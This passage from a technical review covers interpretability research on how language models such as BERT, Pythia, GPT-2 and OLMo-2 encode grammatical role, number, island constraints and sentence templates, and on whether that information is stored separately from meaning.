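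Unlike the Jabberwocky sentences, these use real words whose meanings suggest the wrong grammatical role. In BERT's early layers, the probe seems to detect grammatical role only because it can predict the role from what the noun refers to. The later layers also represent the noun's actual role in the sentence.

The experiment doesn't show whether that role is grammatical or semantic. All the clauses had a subject and a direct object, so they were active, and the subject of an active clause is usually the agent. Passive sentences would separate the two kinds of role.

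Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, compared syntax with semantic roles in four large language models. The overall similarity between two sentences' vectors depended on whether the sentences had similar syntax, but not on whether they assigned the roles of agent and patient (the one acted upon) in the same way. People's similarity judgments did depend on the roles. The researchers found little evidence of role information in any subset of hidden units, but some attention heads captured the roles robustly and independently of syntax.

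This counts against a single strong direction for both subject and agent. It also suggests a possibility missing from the argument: a model may compute roles in attention as needed and give them little weight in the stored vectors. However, a search through individual units can miss a subspace that is rotated relative to them. The polar probe for Llama 3 did find directions for relations such as who helps whom, even with active and passive sentences mixed. None of these studies deleted a direction for grammatical role and measured whether the model still represented the agent, so shared storage remains possible.

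### Plural nouns and plural verbs

Number is easier to test because it has a clear grammatical effect. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) gave BERT sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies" and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to "goes" than to "go". They then used INLP to erase number from the vector of either the subject or the missing verb. They trained one eraser on nouns, one on verbs and one on a mixture of the two.

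Erasing the noun encoding of grammatical number from the subject made BERT worse at choosing the verb. Erasing the verb encoding from the subject did no harm, and neither did erasing the noun encoding from the missing verb. BERT therefore uses different directions for grammatical number in nouns and in verbs. However, a single linear probe trained on both recovered number almost perfectly, so high accuracy from a shared probe does not prove that the model uses a shared direction.

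The copying happens in the middle of the network. Erasing number was harmful at the subject only up to layer 8 and at the verb position only after layer 9. Much of the information reaches the verb position through other words. When Lasri and colleagues blocked attention from the verb position to the subject, accuracy fell by about 10%, but when they stopped every word from attending to the subject, it fell by up to about 40%.

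These are copies in different words, and both serve grammar. The experiment is still a good model for testing grammar against meaning. One could learn an eraser from verb agreement alone, apply it to the subject, and test whether the model can still answer whether there was one boy or several.

In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study newer models and found directions that seem to combine number with meaning. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a learned list of thousands. Most of the analysis was on Pythia-70m, a very small decoder, with further tests on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b.

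In Pythia's stored word entries, the plural features differ in the kinds of noun they mark most strongly:

- One marks people and organisations, such as "teachers", "farmers" and "communities".
- Another marks mostly concrete objects, such as "lamps" and "trucks".
- A third marks words connected with art, learning and religion, such as "poems" and "churches".

To measure a feature's effect on grammar, Solinsky and Pakhomov took pairs of sentences such as "The man that the dog bites" and "The men that the dog bites". They set the feature in the plural sentence to its value in the singular one and measured how far the model's preference for singular verbs moved towards its preference in the singular sentence. Each of the three features above accounted for slightly more than half of the difference in preference (0.53 to 0.55).

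A direction that distinguishes people from objects also controls verb agreement. This could mean that the model stores number and animacy together, but a sparse autoencoder could also produce this result if the two were perpendicular. Suppose the first coordinate represents plural and the second represents living things, so that "men" is (1, 1) and "lamps" is (1, −1). An autoencoder that must describe each word with as few features as possible can learn (1, 1) as "plural people" and (1, −1) as "plural objects". Removing either feature changes agreement because both include the plural coordinate.

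The published effects also suggest that the features overlap. Eight plural features had notable effects on these sentences, and their effects add up to 3.6 times the total difference between singular and plural, so they can't all be separate, additive contributions. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their autoencoders split some features that should be one. In Gemma and Llama, a single plural feature was dominant across all the sentence types they tested.

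Other features promote plural verbs. One favours "are" and "have", along with the French "sont" and the Portuguese "são". After a plural subject, Pythia places a plural feature on every word of the clause that follows. This feature helps with agreement over long distances but can cause errors when a singular noun in that clause needs its own verb. The model evidently copies number routinely, at least from one word to another.

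The plural noun features are the best candidates for shared storage among these cases, but the study tests only their effect on agreement. A full test would also measure whether changing them affects how many people or objects the model treats the sentence as describing.

### Questions about joined phrases

Some grammatical restrictions seem to depend on meaning. English speakers accept "I know what she looked down and saw", but most find "I know what he hates art and loves" odd. In both sentences, "what" stands for the missing object of the second verb. Linguists call this extraction, and they call a phrase that blocks it an island. A traditional rule forbids extraction from one of two joined phrases unless it also occurs from the other, which wrongly excludes the first sentence.

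*Causal Drawbridges* (Boguraev and Mahowald, 2026) compared 25 language models with human ratings of such sentences. For each model, it measured how much more strongly the model expected a missing object after "what" than after "that". This measure's correlation with the human ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.80, so the models reproduced much of the gradual difference in acceptability.

They then looked for the cause in three small models, including GPT-2, by learning one direction a at a time. If b and s are the vectors at the same place in two sentences, the intervention replaces b with

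b + ((s − b)·a) a,

where a has length 1. With b = (1, 5), s = (4, 2) and a = (1, 0), the result is (4, 5). Only the component along a has changed. Training finds the direction for which this change best makes the model predict the continuation that suits the other sentence.

A direction learned from ordinary questions, such as "I saw what she got", also worked on joined phrases. It worked better on phrases where the models more readily allowed extraction. The models seem to use one general mechanism for extraction and to block it more in some phrases than in others.

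Boguraev and Mahowald also learned directions that turn a blocked phrase into an acceptable one. One of these directions affects GPT-2 at the word "and". To find out what it encodes, they measured where the vectors of 100,000 short passages from old books lay along it. Phrases such as "crept up and stolen", where "and" links stages of an event, lay near the acceptable end, as did words expressing purpose or cause, such as "to" and "for". Lists such as "meat and bread" and "books and papers" lay near the blocked end, along with "or" and "nor".

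They suggest that the model represents two kinds of "and", one that relates events and one that only joins items. If so, the grammar of extraction would depend on meaning. But they describe the analysis as qualitative and do not rule out simpler explanations, such as a difference in whether the first verb takes an object.

Their examples suggest that the direction could instead encode the word class GPT-2 predicts next, which is a grammatical property. The phrases at the acceptable end join verbs, while those at the blocked end join nouns. At "and" in "what she baked cookies and won", GPT-2 could predict another noun, as in "cookies and bread". After "looked down and", it has to predict something else.

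If the proposed explanation is right, this is correlated use, since the model's expectation of a missing object depends on a representation of how two events relate. It would be shared storage only if moving the representation of "and" along the same direction also changed what the model infers about the events, such as whether she looked down in order to see something.

### Sentence patterns and subject matter

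Syntax can also become a clue to meaning because certain topics tend to appear in certain sentence patterns. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues created this correlation deliberately in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025). They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 statements linking pairs of names, such as a place and its country. Each type of relation had its own part-of-speech template. They chose wording that gave no clue to the topic, such as "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with".

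They then tested whether the models could still complete the pairs when the template belonged to a different topic. They also kept the usual template but replaced key words with their opposites, or with random words of the same class. The table shows the share of correct completions.

| Model size | Usual template | Another topic's template | Opposites, usual template | Random words, usual template |
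|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 42% | 90% | 24% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 51% | 90% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 40% | 93% | 13% |

Changing only the template to one from another topic lowered accuracy by 41 to 54 points, and larger models were no more robust. Replacing words with their opposites had almost no effect. However, accuracy was low when the template was filled with random words, so the models seem to use the template as one clue among several.

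The evidence from ordinary training data is weaker. On a sentiment classification task with prompts reworded using synonyms, OLMo-2-7B had an accuracy of 85% with templates that Shaib and colleagues counted as familiar and 48% with the others. But they counted a template as familiar for a given example if the model had answered correctly with the original wording. A model is likely to do worse on rewordings of prompts it has already failed, whatever the reason, so the sorting itself produces part of the difference. GPT-4o fell from 69% to 36% on the same task, but the team call this result speculative because they could not confirm what data the model was trained on.

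The fine-tuning experiment clearly shows models using templates and topics together because the two were correlated in the training data. It provides no evidence that the models store them together, because the team measured only the models' answers. A model could store templates and topics in perpendicular subspaces and still add up the evidence from both when it chooses an answer. Deleting the syntactic subspace would then lower its accuracy on factual questions, even though the facts are stored elsewhere. One could test this by training the same model on text in which every topic appears in many different templates. The loss of accuracy should then largely disappear if it came from the correlation, but not if the two kinds of information share a direction.
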